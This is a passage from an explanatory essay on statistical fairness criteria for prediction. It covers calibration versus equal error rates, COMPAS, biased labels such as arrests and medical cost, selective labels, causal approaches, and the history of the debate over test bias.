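In the training-course example, the selection gap is 0.3 / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.4, the difference between selecting 60% and 20%. The selection gap cannot be smaller than the base-rate gap, and it grows as the decision becomes less informative. With a PPV of 60% and an FOR of 30%, close to the COMPAS figures, a base-rate gap of 12 points would produce a selection gap of 40 points. The actual selection gap was 24 points because sufficiency held only roughly, with PPV and FOR both somewhat higher for Black defendants.

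If a decision satisfies separation, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it violates sufficiency. Base rates of 51% and 39% correspond to prior odds of 1.04 and 0.64. Suppose the decision selects 50% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups, so that selection has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The posterior odds are then 2.6 and 1.6, and the predictive values are about 72% and 62%. Among the people it rejects, 39% and 29% are positive. With equal error rates, the groups therefore differ by almost 11 points in the share of positives, both among those selected and among those rejected.

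When error rates are equal, a more accurate decision leaves a smaller gap in PPV between the groups. Their posterior odds always differ by the same factor, about 1.6, but that factor makes less difference in percentage points when the probabilities are close to 100%. Reducing the gap to 5 points would require a likelihood ratio of about 9.4, which gives PPVs of 91% and 86%.

An organization could instead spread the violations over all the rates. Let S be TPR − FPR and V be PPV − FOR, both in the group with the lower base rate. The base-rate gap is at most the larger gap in the predictive rates (PPV and FOR) plus V times the selection gap. The selection gap, in turn, is at most the larger error-rate gap plus S times the base-rate gap. Combining the two gives, for any decision better than chance,

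base-rate gap × (1 − S × V) ≤ larger predictive-rate gap + V × larger error-rate gap

For COMPAS, S and V are both about 0.3. With a base-rate gap of 12 points, the left-hand side is 10.9 points, so at least one of the four gaps must be 8.4 points or more. S and V would have to be nearly 0.6 for all four gaps to stay within 5 points.

### Calibration with one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, require fewer conditions but require them to hold exactly. They keep calibration within groups and equality of just one error measure, such as the average score of positives, the average score of negatives, or a weighted sum of the two errors. Their method randomly selects some members of the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with the group's base rate.

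In the training-course example, people who would complete the course have an average score of 0.77 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 2. If the office gave a random 44% of group 1 a score of 0.5, the average for those who would complete the course in group 1 would fall to 0.65, matching group 2. The scores would stay calibrated, because half of any random sample of group 1 would complete the course. But the average for those who would not complete it would rise from 0.23 to 0.35 in group 1 and stay at 0.0875 in group 2, so the gap between the groups would almost double.

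Sometimes the method cannot work. To equalize the average scores of negatives instead, the office would have to raise group 2's average from 0.0875 to 0.23. Withholding everything it knew about group 2 would raise that average only to 0.2, because everyone in the group would then receive that score.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error than this one, provided that a solution exists and nobody can find a better score for the group with the higher error. They still find the solution unsatisfactory. About 267 high scorers in group 1, chosen at random, would have their scores lowered from 0.80 to 0.50, while nobody in group 2 would get a more accurate score. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care and criminal justice. After testing the method on several data sets, they suggest that it may be better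 to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to keep a relaxed version of both.

### Training a model to keep every gap small

Gultchin and colleagues disagree with that advice and set no tolerance in advance. They train models to be accurate while penalizing the largest gap between two groups in true positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value or false omission rate. Closing one gap then does little to reduce the penalty if another becomes larger.

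On COMPAS data with base rates of 53% and 39%, a model without the penalty had a gap of about 20 points in true positive rates. With the penalty, the average gaps over 40 runs were 9 points in true positive rates, 4 in false positive rates and 12 in PPV. If the model was about as informative as COMPAS, the inequality above implies that the largest gap could not be below about 10 points, so little further reduction was possible. On data from a US education survey, the gap in PPV was still 21 points. On Adult, the gaps were 10 points in PPV and 12 in FOR.

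The best results came from an artificial task in which Gultchin and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green, and the model predicted whether each digit was 5 or higher. The base rates for the two colours were 69% and 29%, yet all four gaps were between 3 and 4 points. The model misclassified fewer than 4% of the images, so the task was close to the exception for perfect prediction. The results are better balanced than those of a method that equalizes only true positive rates, but on the real data the groups still differed considerably on at least one measure.

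### Are near-fair models common?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorem matters less in practice than people assume. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that Chouldechova's identity allows. They let each rate differ between groups by up to 0, 2, 5 or 10 points. The count rose from 3,640 with no difference allowed to 199,314 at 10 points. At 5 points, they found many combinations when base rates were less than 20 points apart.

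They then looked for such combinations in five data sets: Ukrainian exam results, Portuguese pupils' marks, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and US census records. For each of 32 pairs of an outcome and a group attribute, they checked whether they could select a set of people, 70% of them positive, while keeping the gaps in all three rates small. They found such a set for 29 of the 32 pairs, at least for some selection sizes. They found none for the German-language exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students.

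This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the search program had access to everyone's outcome when it chose the sets. An admissions office that already knew who would finish could produce almost any error rates it liked. Bell and colleagues say that a suitable set implies a suitable model, since a function could list the people to select, but they leave open how to find such a model from features alone.

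Their criteria also cover only half of sufficiency. Suppose the base rates are 51% and 39%, and a decision has these rates:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (base rate 51%) | 50% | 25% | 68% | 41% |
| Group 2 (base rate 39%) | 55% | 20% | 64% | 26% |

The first three gaps are within 5 points, even though this decision is not much more informative than COMPAS. But Bell and colleagues do not restrict the gap in FOR, the error rate among the people whom the decision rejects, and that gap is almost 15 points.

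They also give an exact formula for the share of possible error rates that meet a tolerance, but it uses accuracy in place of PPV. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 10 points apart, the share is 100%. Nearly equal accuracy is therefore a weak requirement, and this result tells us nothing about sufficiency.

### Whom a tolerated gap falls on

Bell and colleagues found that the criteria were easier to meet when an organization selected few people. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, but a suitable set of 5 to 10% of patients still existed. One reason is that the error-rate criteria are easy to meet when the rates are low. A set with 5% of the patients, 70% of them diabetic, contains only about 6% of all diabetic patients. If it included 8% of the diabetic patients in one group and 3% in the other, the gap would be within 5 points, but a diabetic patient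 in the first group would be more than twice as likely to be selected.

Than (2026) makes this objection to absolute gaps in general in *No-Free-Fairness*. The ratio between two error rates is 1 + gap / lower rate, so the same gap means a larger ratio when the rates are low. A gap of 5 points could be a modest difference, between 40% and 45%, or a sixfold one, between 1% and 6%. Ratios can also mislead, because they can be huge when both rates are negligible, so Than sets a minimum for the rate in the denominator.

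Neither measure reflects how many people are affected or how much each is harmed. ProPublica's data include 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Raising their false positive rate by 5 percentage points would give about 90 more of them a medium or high score, and some might spend longer in jail because of it.

In a 2025 paper, Benger and Ligett measure how far a score is from separation and from sufficiency. For separation, they take people with the same outcome, compare the distribution of scores in each group with that in the whole population, and average the differences over everyone. For sufficiency, they do the same with the distribution of outcomes among people with the same score. Because both measures are averages, they can hide large gaps. Benger and Ligett ask how small one deviation can be for each value of the other, rather than setting a fixed tolerance.

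If the available features contain all the information that the group gives about the outcome, the trade-off between deviating from separation and deviating from sufficiency follows a convex curve. A constant score, which satisfies separation, lies at one end, and scores that satisfy sufficiency lie at the other. Because the curve is convex, giving up a little sufficiency may improve separation by a relatively large amount. If the features leave out too much about the group, however, no score based on them can satisfy sufficiency. Benger and Ligett illustrate the curves only with simulated data and do not provide an efficient way to compute the best scores.

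They acknowledge that their averages give small groups little weight. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the people with each outcome, and its selection rate is 30 percentage points lower than that of everyone else with the same outcome. The deviation from separation, measured as the average absolute difference in selection rates, is only about 1.2 points, so the decision would fall within a tolerance of 2 points.

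### Why a list of satisfied criteria is not enough

An organization that meets every criterion on its list still cannot conclude that the groups are alike. Smola and Smola prove this for finite lists of criteria that each compare an average between groups, such as the mean test mark or the share of people above a threshold. If the groups' features have different distributions, another criterion of this kind fails even when every criterion on the list holds.

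Suppose the training-course office gives an entrance test with four possible marks:

| Mark | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Group 2 | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

Both groups have an average mark of 50, and half of each group scores above 50. An auditor who checked only these two facts would miss that 45% of group 2 scores above 70, compared with 25% of group 1.

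The auditor could add that threshold to the list of checks. With only four possible marks, three well-chosen checks are enough to guarantee identical distributions. If the features can take infinitely many values, no finite list is enough. A list of m checks, plus the requirement that the shares add up to 100%, gives m + 1 equations. Someone who can adjust m + 2 shares can always satisfy them all and still make the groups differ. In Adult, COMPAS and the California data, Smola and Smola reweighted the groups until the average of every feature matched, and a statistical test still detected a difference between them.

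The conflicts among independence, separation and sufficiency are incompatibilities, whereas the checklist theorem concerns criteria that do hold together and applies even when base rates are equal. Smola and Smola call the theorem's result an "insufficiency", a term unrelated to the sufficiency criterion. They connect the two kinds of result through scores with infinitely many values. An auditor must check infinitely many thresholds to guarantee independence or separation for such a score. If the auditor demands both guarantees when base rates differ, the original conflict returns, and only a score with no predictive signal can pass.

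The theorem counts any difference in the distribution of features as a failure to treat the groups alike, but an auditor may need to guarantee much less. For a yes-or-no decision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates fully establish separation. Smola and Smola also accept that a difference the list misses may not matter for a given decision. In the entrance test, the missed difference has no effect on selection rates while the pass mark is 50. If the office raised the pass mark to 70, it would admit group 2 at almost twice the rate of group 1.

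## Whether the recorded base rates can be trusted

The proofs hold for any target, including a badly chosen or badly recorded one. If Y is arrest, their results apply to offending only as far as arrests reflect it. A recorded gap in base rates can mislead in three ways. The label may stand in for something else, as arrest does for offending and medical cost for medical need. Officials may record the outcome more often in one group than in another. Or they may see the outcome only for the people they selected.

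### Equal offending, unequal records

Suppose that in each of two groups, 400 of 1,000 people commit an offence, but police record 60% of the offenders in group 1 and only 30% in group 2. A perfect predictor of offending flags exactly 400 people in each group. An auditor who has only the police records would find:

| | Flagged | Of those, on record | Apparent positive predictive value (PPV) | Apparent false positive rate |
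|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 | 240 | 60% | 160 / 760 = 21% |
| Group 2 | 400 | 120 | 30% | 280 / 880 = 32% |

The predictor makes no mistakes and the true base rates are equal, so it meets all three criteria. But the recorded base rates are 24% and 12%, and when judged against the records, it fails both separation and sufficiency. The auditor would conclude that the predictor treats group 2 too harshly.

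A model trained on the records would look better when tested against them but would be worse. If it could identify who offends and which group they belong to, it would give offenders scores calibrated to the records, 0.6 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. A court that detained everyone who scored above 0.5 would detain every offender in group 1 and none in group 2.

So a label error can create an apparent conflict. It can also hide a real one, because a group's recorded base rate is its true rate times the share of its positives that officials record. If they miss more positives in the group with the higher true rate, the recorded rates move closer together and may even match. Suppose 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 offend, but police record 30% of the offenders in group 1 and 60% in group 2. Both recorded base rates are then 12%. Now suppose a decision flags 300 people in each group, including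 250 offenders in group 1 and 125 in group 2, and that police are equally likely to record flagged and unflagged offenders:

| | On the records, both groups | In truth, group 1 | In truth, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 8% | 22% |
| PPV | 25% | 83% | 42% |
| False omission rate | 6% | 21% | 11% |

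This decision meets all three criteria when measured against the records, but someone who has not actually offended is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group 2 as in group 1.

The true positive rate is correct in both examples because recording depends only on a person's group and whether they offended, so the recorded offenders are a fair sample of all offenders in their group. If police watch flagged people more closely, that rate is wrong too.

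### Cost in place of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to include those above the 55th.

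The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year, on the assumption that the patients who cost most need most care. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could check the same score against both cost and illness:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
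| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost, but at the same score Black patients were sicker, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Since the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, an accurate prediction of cost understates Black patients' need.

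A simulation of the effect on selection replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm knows in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on different labels, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled their share, but the gain was much smaller than in the simulation.

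The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that the original label, cost, would have passed a conventional validity check because it reliably measures how much care people use.

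Changing the label from cost to illness widened the gap between the groups' base rates. Black patients' care cost 12% more than white patients' on average ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20), so the cost label left out much of the difference in need. A score calibrated for illness therefore has to rate Black patients higher on average, which takes it further from independence.

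### How far arrests misstate offending

The records of some offences are clearly distorted. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used the phone locations of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to measure how fast they drove. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) adds that the study found no discernible difference in how the groups drove. A model trained on tickets would therefore learn a gap in base rates that the study did not find in the driving itself.

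Drug offences seem to follow the same pattern. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often.

For violent crime, by contrast, *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report, found little sign that arrests misstate Black or white people's shares of offending. It compared arrests with a national survey that asks victims to describe their attackers. Black people were 29% of the offenders whom victims described, 35% of those in incidents reported to police, and 33% of the people arrested. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault together, there was no statistically significant difference between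 the share of offenders and the share of arrests for either Black or white people. Hispanic people made up a larger share of arrests than of offenders, but part of that gap may arise because victims did not always know an attacker's ethnicity.

Arrests can even distort the comparison in the other direction. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

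| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

The gaps in arrest rates between Black and white offenders are small for murder and rape but large for robbery and assault. Where Black offenders are less likely to be arrested, arrest records understate their offending relative to that of white offenders, and the true base-rate gap is wider than the recorded one. Differences between cities explain much of the gap in arrest rates. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% had a Black offender, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% did. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust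 the police may be less willing to help the police. The data do not show which, and they exclude unreported crimes.

It is tempting to think that the COMPAS error-rate gaps would disappear if police recorded all reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tested this by assuming that white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants, and that police had missed the difference. In ProPublica's counts, that means about 296 unrecorded white reoffenders. What follows depends on their scores:

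- If they had the same mix of scores as recorded white reoffenders, the white false positive rate would fall from 23% to 16%, against 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate would stay at 48%.
- If they had the same mix as white defendants with no new arrest, the white false negative rate would rise from 48% to about 55%, against 28% for Black defendants. The false positive rate would stay at 23%.

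In each case, one of the two error-rate gaps widens. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova prove that unrecorded reoffending among white defendants could not have narrowed both gaps, whichever defendants it involved. Their main analysis assumes that the records for Black defendants are complete and that nobody was wrongly arrested. Under those assumptions, if the true base rates were equal, COMPAS would still have unequal error rates, and a difference in base rates could not explain them.

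### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

A judge who detains a defendant does not learn whether that person would have come to court or committed a new crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how earlier bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk scores predict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects lenders, who do not see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

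The training-course example has so far assumed that someone knows who would complete the course. An office that admits every high scorer sees outcomes only for those it admits, 600 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and 80% of them complete the course in each group. If an auditor used only these 800 people, the base rates would look equal. The true and false positive rates would both be 100% in each group, because everyone in the data got a place. The auditor would find no conflict between the three criteria, although the base rates among all applicants are 50% and 20%.

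The office can still calculate selection rates and PPV. Selection rates need no outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, and PPV uses only the people the office admitted. The base rate, both error rates and the false omission rate all depend on people it refused. Without further assumptions, the office can say only that between 48% and 88% of group 1 would complete the course, and between 16% and 96% of group 2, so group 2 could have the higher base rate. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that such data cannot determine disparities that condition on the outcome unless the analyst adds assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that observed outcomes may also overstate accuracy, for instance if the people whom judges denied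 bail would not have reoffended.

A common remedy is to predict the missing outcomes from those of accepted people with similar features. This assumes that accepted and refused people with the same features have the same chances, which fails if a judge noticed something that is not in the file. It also requires accepted people who resemble the refused ones, and the training-course office has none for its low scorers because it has never admitted one.

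A lottery avoids both problems. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes methods that give everyone some chance of selection and then weight each observed outcome by the inverse of that chance. If the office admitted a tenth of its low scorers at random, it would take 40 from group 1 and 80 from group 2. On average, two and four of them would complete the course. Each counts ten times, which adds 20 to the 480 completers among group 1's high scorers and 40 to the 160 in group 2, giving the true totals of 500 and 200. But the office would give 120 places to low scorers, only about six of whom would finish, and with such small numbers one year's estimate could be far off. The equivalent in a bail court is to randomly release some of the defendants whom the judge would otherwise detain.

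### What causal approaches add

Even complete and accurate counts of scores, recorded outcomes and groups do not show why the outcomes differ. Suppose the college's records show that 200 people in group 2 would complete the course. Perhaps the records are right, and another 300 would finish if they could afford childcare. Or perhaps 500 would finish, but the college loses the paperwork for 300 of them. Both explanations can produce the same eight counts, and therefore the same results for independence, separation and sufficiency, which depend only on those counts. But the remedy is childcare in the first case and better record-keeping in the second. To tell which explanation is right, the college needs evidence from outside the table, much as blood tests revealed the flaws in the cost label and phone locations revealed those in the speeding tickets.

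Causal approaches add a model of how the data arose. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. They show that which of the three criteria matches this standard depends on where the gap came from:

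| Source of the gap | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects whether officials record the outcome | Police record one group's offences more often | Independence |
| Outcome and group affect who enters the data | Sicker and richer patients are more likely to have lab tests | Separation |
| Features and group affect who enters the data | A bank has data only on its own customers | Sufficiency |

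In the police example, group has no effect on offending itself. A counterfactually fair predictor uses no feature that group affects, so its predictions have the same distribution in both groups and satisfy independence.

This offers a way to choose between criteria, but it depends on strong assumptions. All three cases assume that group does not itself affect the true outcome. That excludes the childcare history, in which members of group 2 really are less likely to finish because of a disadvantage. The match also assumes that separate effects do not happen to cancel. If they did, a rule could equalize selection rates without being counterfactually fair. The counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant, Bob, and ask what it would mean for him to be white. It could mean that he had white parents but grew up in the same neighbourhood, or that his family's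 whole history was different.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, allow group membership to affect the outcome and divide its influence into pathways. A direct effect runs straight from race to the prediction. An indirect effect runs through something that race influences, such as the number of prior offences. A spurious association comes from characteristics that vary with race without being caused by it, such as age in their COMPAS model. Someone then has to decide which pathways are legitimate, an idea Plečko and Bareinboim take from "business necessity", the legal doctrine that lets an employer use a characteristic associated with a protected group if it is relevant to the job.

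A legitimate pathway's effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome, and any other pathway must have no effect on the prediction. Ruling out every pathway leads to independence, allowing every pathway leads to sufficiency, and allowing only some gives a position in between.

They applied this to COMPAS, imagining a court that allows differences due to age and sex but no others. The table shows how much each pathway contributes to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points:

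| | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious (age and sex) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails this test because its direct and indirect effects are not zero. Race had almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending but a six-point direct effect on the predictions, and error rates alone would not reveal this difference.

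Plečko and Bareinboim's method does not fully reconcile independence with sufficiency. When they varied which pathways were allowed, the predictions closest to independence were furthest from sufficiency, and vice versa. The theorem still applies, and separation plays no part in their scheme. The method does give people a more specific question to argue about, such as whether prior offences are a fair reason for a difference between groups. It assumes that no hidden factor affects both race and the other variables, or both the features and the outcome. Its outcome is still recorded reoffending, so if police record one group's offences more often, a predictor that reproduces a "legitimate" effect also reproduces that bias.

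### Changing the conditions or the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that choosing among metrics is the wrong response because it treats one decision in isolation, with everything before and after it fixed. His main example is a perfect risk score for defendants awaiting trial, which would satisfy both separation and sufficiency but leave an injustice in place. If Black defendants reoffend more often because of poverty and discrimination, a court that followed the score would still detain them more often, and would in effect punish them for those conditions.

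Green proposes two kinds of reform. The first reduces the differences that exist before the decision, through education, welfare and affordable housing, and by decriminalizing conduct that legislators criminalized to subjugate minorities. If this made the base rates equal, the theorem would no longer apply. The second reduces the harm that follows from a high score, by having courts detain fewer people or respond to risk with practical support. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

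This second reform leaves the conflict in place but reduces its consequences. Under Chouldechova's simple sentencing rule, for example, cutting the range of possible sentences from 12 months to three would shrink the racial gap in average sentences among people who did not reoffend from about 2.6 months to under three weeks.

One objection is that someone must still decide under today's base rates. A judge with bail hearings this morning cannot wait for better housing and does not control what the law allows. Even after the reforms Green cites, courts would have to decide whom to detain among people charged with serious violence. Replacing punishment with support does not remove the problem when support is scarce. The health-care algorithm allocated help, but because of the label it was trained to predict, it still ranked sicker Black patients below healthier white ones. Some base-rate gaps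 also have nothing to do with injustice, such as the difference in disease rates between men and women in an example from Kleinberg and colleagues.

Green does recommend formal criteria where neither the gap in base rates nor the decision reflects or worsens a social hierarchy. But that doesn't cover a judge who faces both problems and still has to rule. Green's argument is stronger when directed at legislators and agencies, who can change the options as well as the threshold. Until they change the options, judges' detention decisions will have some set of error rates for each group, whether or not anyone has chosen a criterion.

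## The dispute between calibration and equal error rates

When base rates differ, an imperfect prediction cannot both mean the same thing across groups and have equal error rates. If fairness requires both, every such prediction is partly unfair, but if it requires only one, there may be no dilemma. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this since the COMPAS dispute of 2016, and psychologists had much the same argument about school and job tests half a century earlier.

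### The testing debate of 1966 to 1976

Entrance tests came under scrutiny after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by most employers and by federally funded universities. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if its predictions for members of that group are consistently too high or too low. She compared the Scholastic Aptitude Test scores and college grades of Black and white students at three colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the groups in how scores predicted grades. At the third, the scores predicted better grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition the test was slightly biased in their favour.

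Cleary's definition is close to sufficiency because it requires that people with the same score do equally well on average, whatever their group. Hutchinson and Mitchell's history of the debate, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), notes that the two are equivalent when scores and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution and the definition holds for every group.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's definition ignored the unequal error rates that arise when base rates differ. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. In the training-course example, admitting every high scorer selects 600 people from group 1, where 500 would complete the course, and 200 from group 2, where 200 would. The ratios are therefore 1.2 and 1. Thorndike's ratio equals the true positive rate divided by the positive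 predictive value (PPV), so equalizing it is a different criterion from both separation and sufficiency.

Two years later, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates and called this "equal opportunity", the name that Hardt and colleagues gave the same criterion in 2016. In *Bias in Selection*, she compared the definitions on invented cases. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants could succeed, and a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups.

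| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal true positive rates (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Under the first rule, about 10% of the minority applicants who could succeed get a place, compared with about 37% of the majority applicants who could. Under Cole's rule, the figure is 32% in both groups. Cole's rule selects slightly more applicants who fail. In the worst of her five cases, the share of selected applicants who succeed falls from 88% to 81%.

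Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that several of these ideas conflict. He expressed each as a condition on the correlation between group and test score. Suppose group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2, and score and outcome have a correlation of 0.5:

| Correlation between group and score | In this example | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group–outcome correlation ÷ score–outcome correlation | 0.4 | Sufficiency (Cleary) |
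| Group–outcome correlation | 0.2 | None of the three (Thorndike) |
| Group–outcome correlation × score–outcome correlation | 0.1 | Separation |
| Zero | 0 | Independence |

The matches with the three modern criteria are exact only for normally distributed variables. The first three conditions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated, the same exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2016. The table also shows that as a test gets worse at predicting, Cleary's definition allows it to favour one group more, while separation allows less favouring. Thorndike's condition lies between the two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

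In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered the full versions of separation and sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions. They recommended neither, because they thought each required unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that part of this reasoning was wrong, since equal error rates do not require equal base rates. The 80/20 rule, for example, has equal error rates for groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. Petersen and Novick also objected more broadly that definitions based on group parity could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted institutions to state openly how much they valued each outcome, including the reduction of disadvantage, and then to maximize expected value.

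The debate ended without agreement. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that research on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have stopped soon after a journal devoted its March 1976 issue to the subject. By then, several researchers had concluded that each definition rested on a value judgement that statistics could not settle. Test designers turned to individual questions, and now call a question unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. This is separation applied to a single question. But they usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so they cannot detect a bias that affects every question.

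### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the dilemma is illusory because most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. He describes a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it violates.

Each person receives a biased coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor would do as well on average.

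Now suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, half of the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
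| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads (Thorndike's ratio) | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is a proposed criterion, and the predictor violates all ten. Of Hedden's eleven criteria, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly close calls, so the predictor makes more mistakes in room B. Since it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. He adds that violating one doesn't make a predictor even partly unfair, because the predictor in the example is perfectly fair. A violation may still be evidence that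 something else is wrong.

The argument does not require coins. Hedden also imagines assigning real people to rooms at random and applying any calibrated algorithm to them, such as one that predicts loan defaults. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but the algorithm would not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

Hedden's example does not vindicate Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, which relied on predictive parity. The PPVs in the two rooms are 75% and 60%, so the example counts against predictive parity as much as against equal error rates. Calibration of the underlying score is the only one of these criteria that the example does not count against.

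The example also gives calibration little positive support, because every score in it is the true chance of heads, so calibration could not have failed. Hedden acknowledges that calibration is just the criterion left after the others are ruled out, and he gives a short separate argument for it. He argues that if a score of 0.6 means different things in different groups, people with the same score are in effect treated differently because of their group. He thinks fairness may require only that each score have the same meaning in every group, which is sufficiency.

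Even calibration can conflict with another common idea of fairness, that predictions should be blind to a person's group. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B have a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor then has to use the person's room. Hedden says that if fairness cannot require both, he would rather give up blindness.

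### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a different standard in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), that people with the same risk should get the same treatment. As with Reich and Vijaykumar's lender, the best threshold then depends only on how bad the two kinds of mistake are. If a wrongful detention is k times as bad as a wrongful release, a court does the least harm by detaining defendants whose risk is above k / (k + 1), which is 80% when k is 4. The formula doesn't include the defendant's group, so if the harms are the same for everyone, the threshold should be too. This idea also goes back to the testing debate, in which Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed in 1971 that employers should require the same minimum chance of success from applicants in every group.

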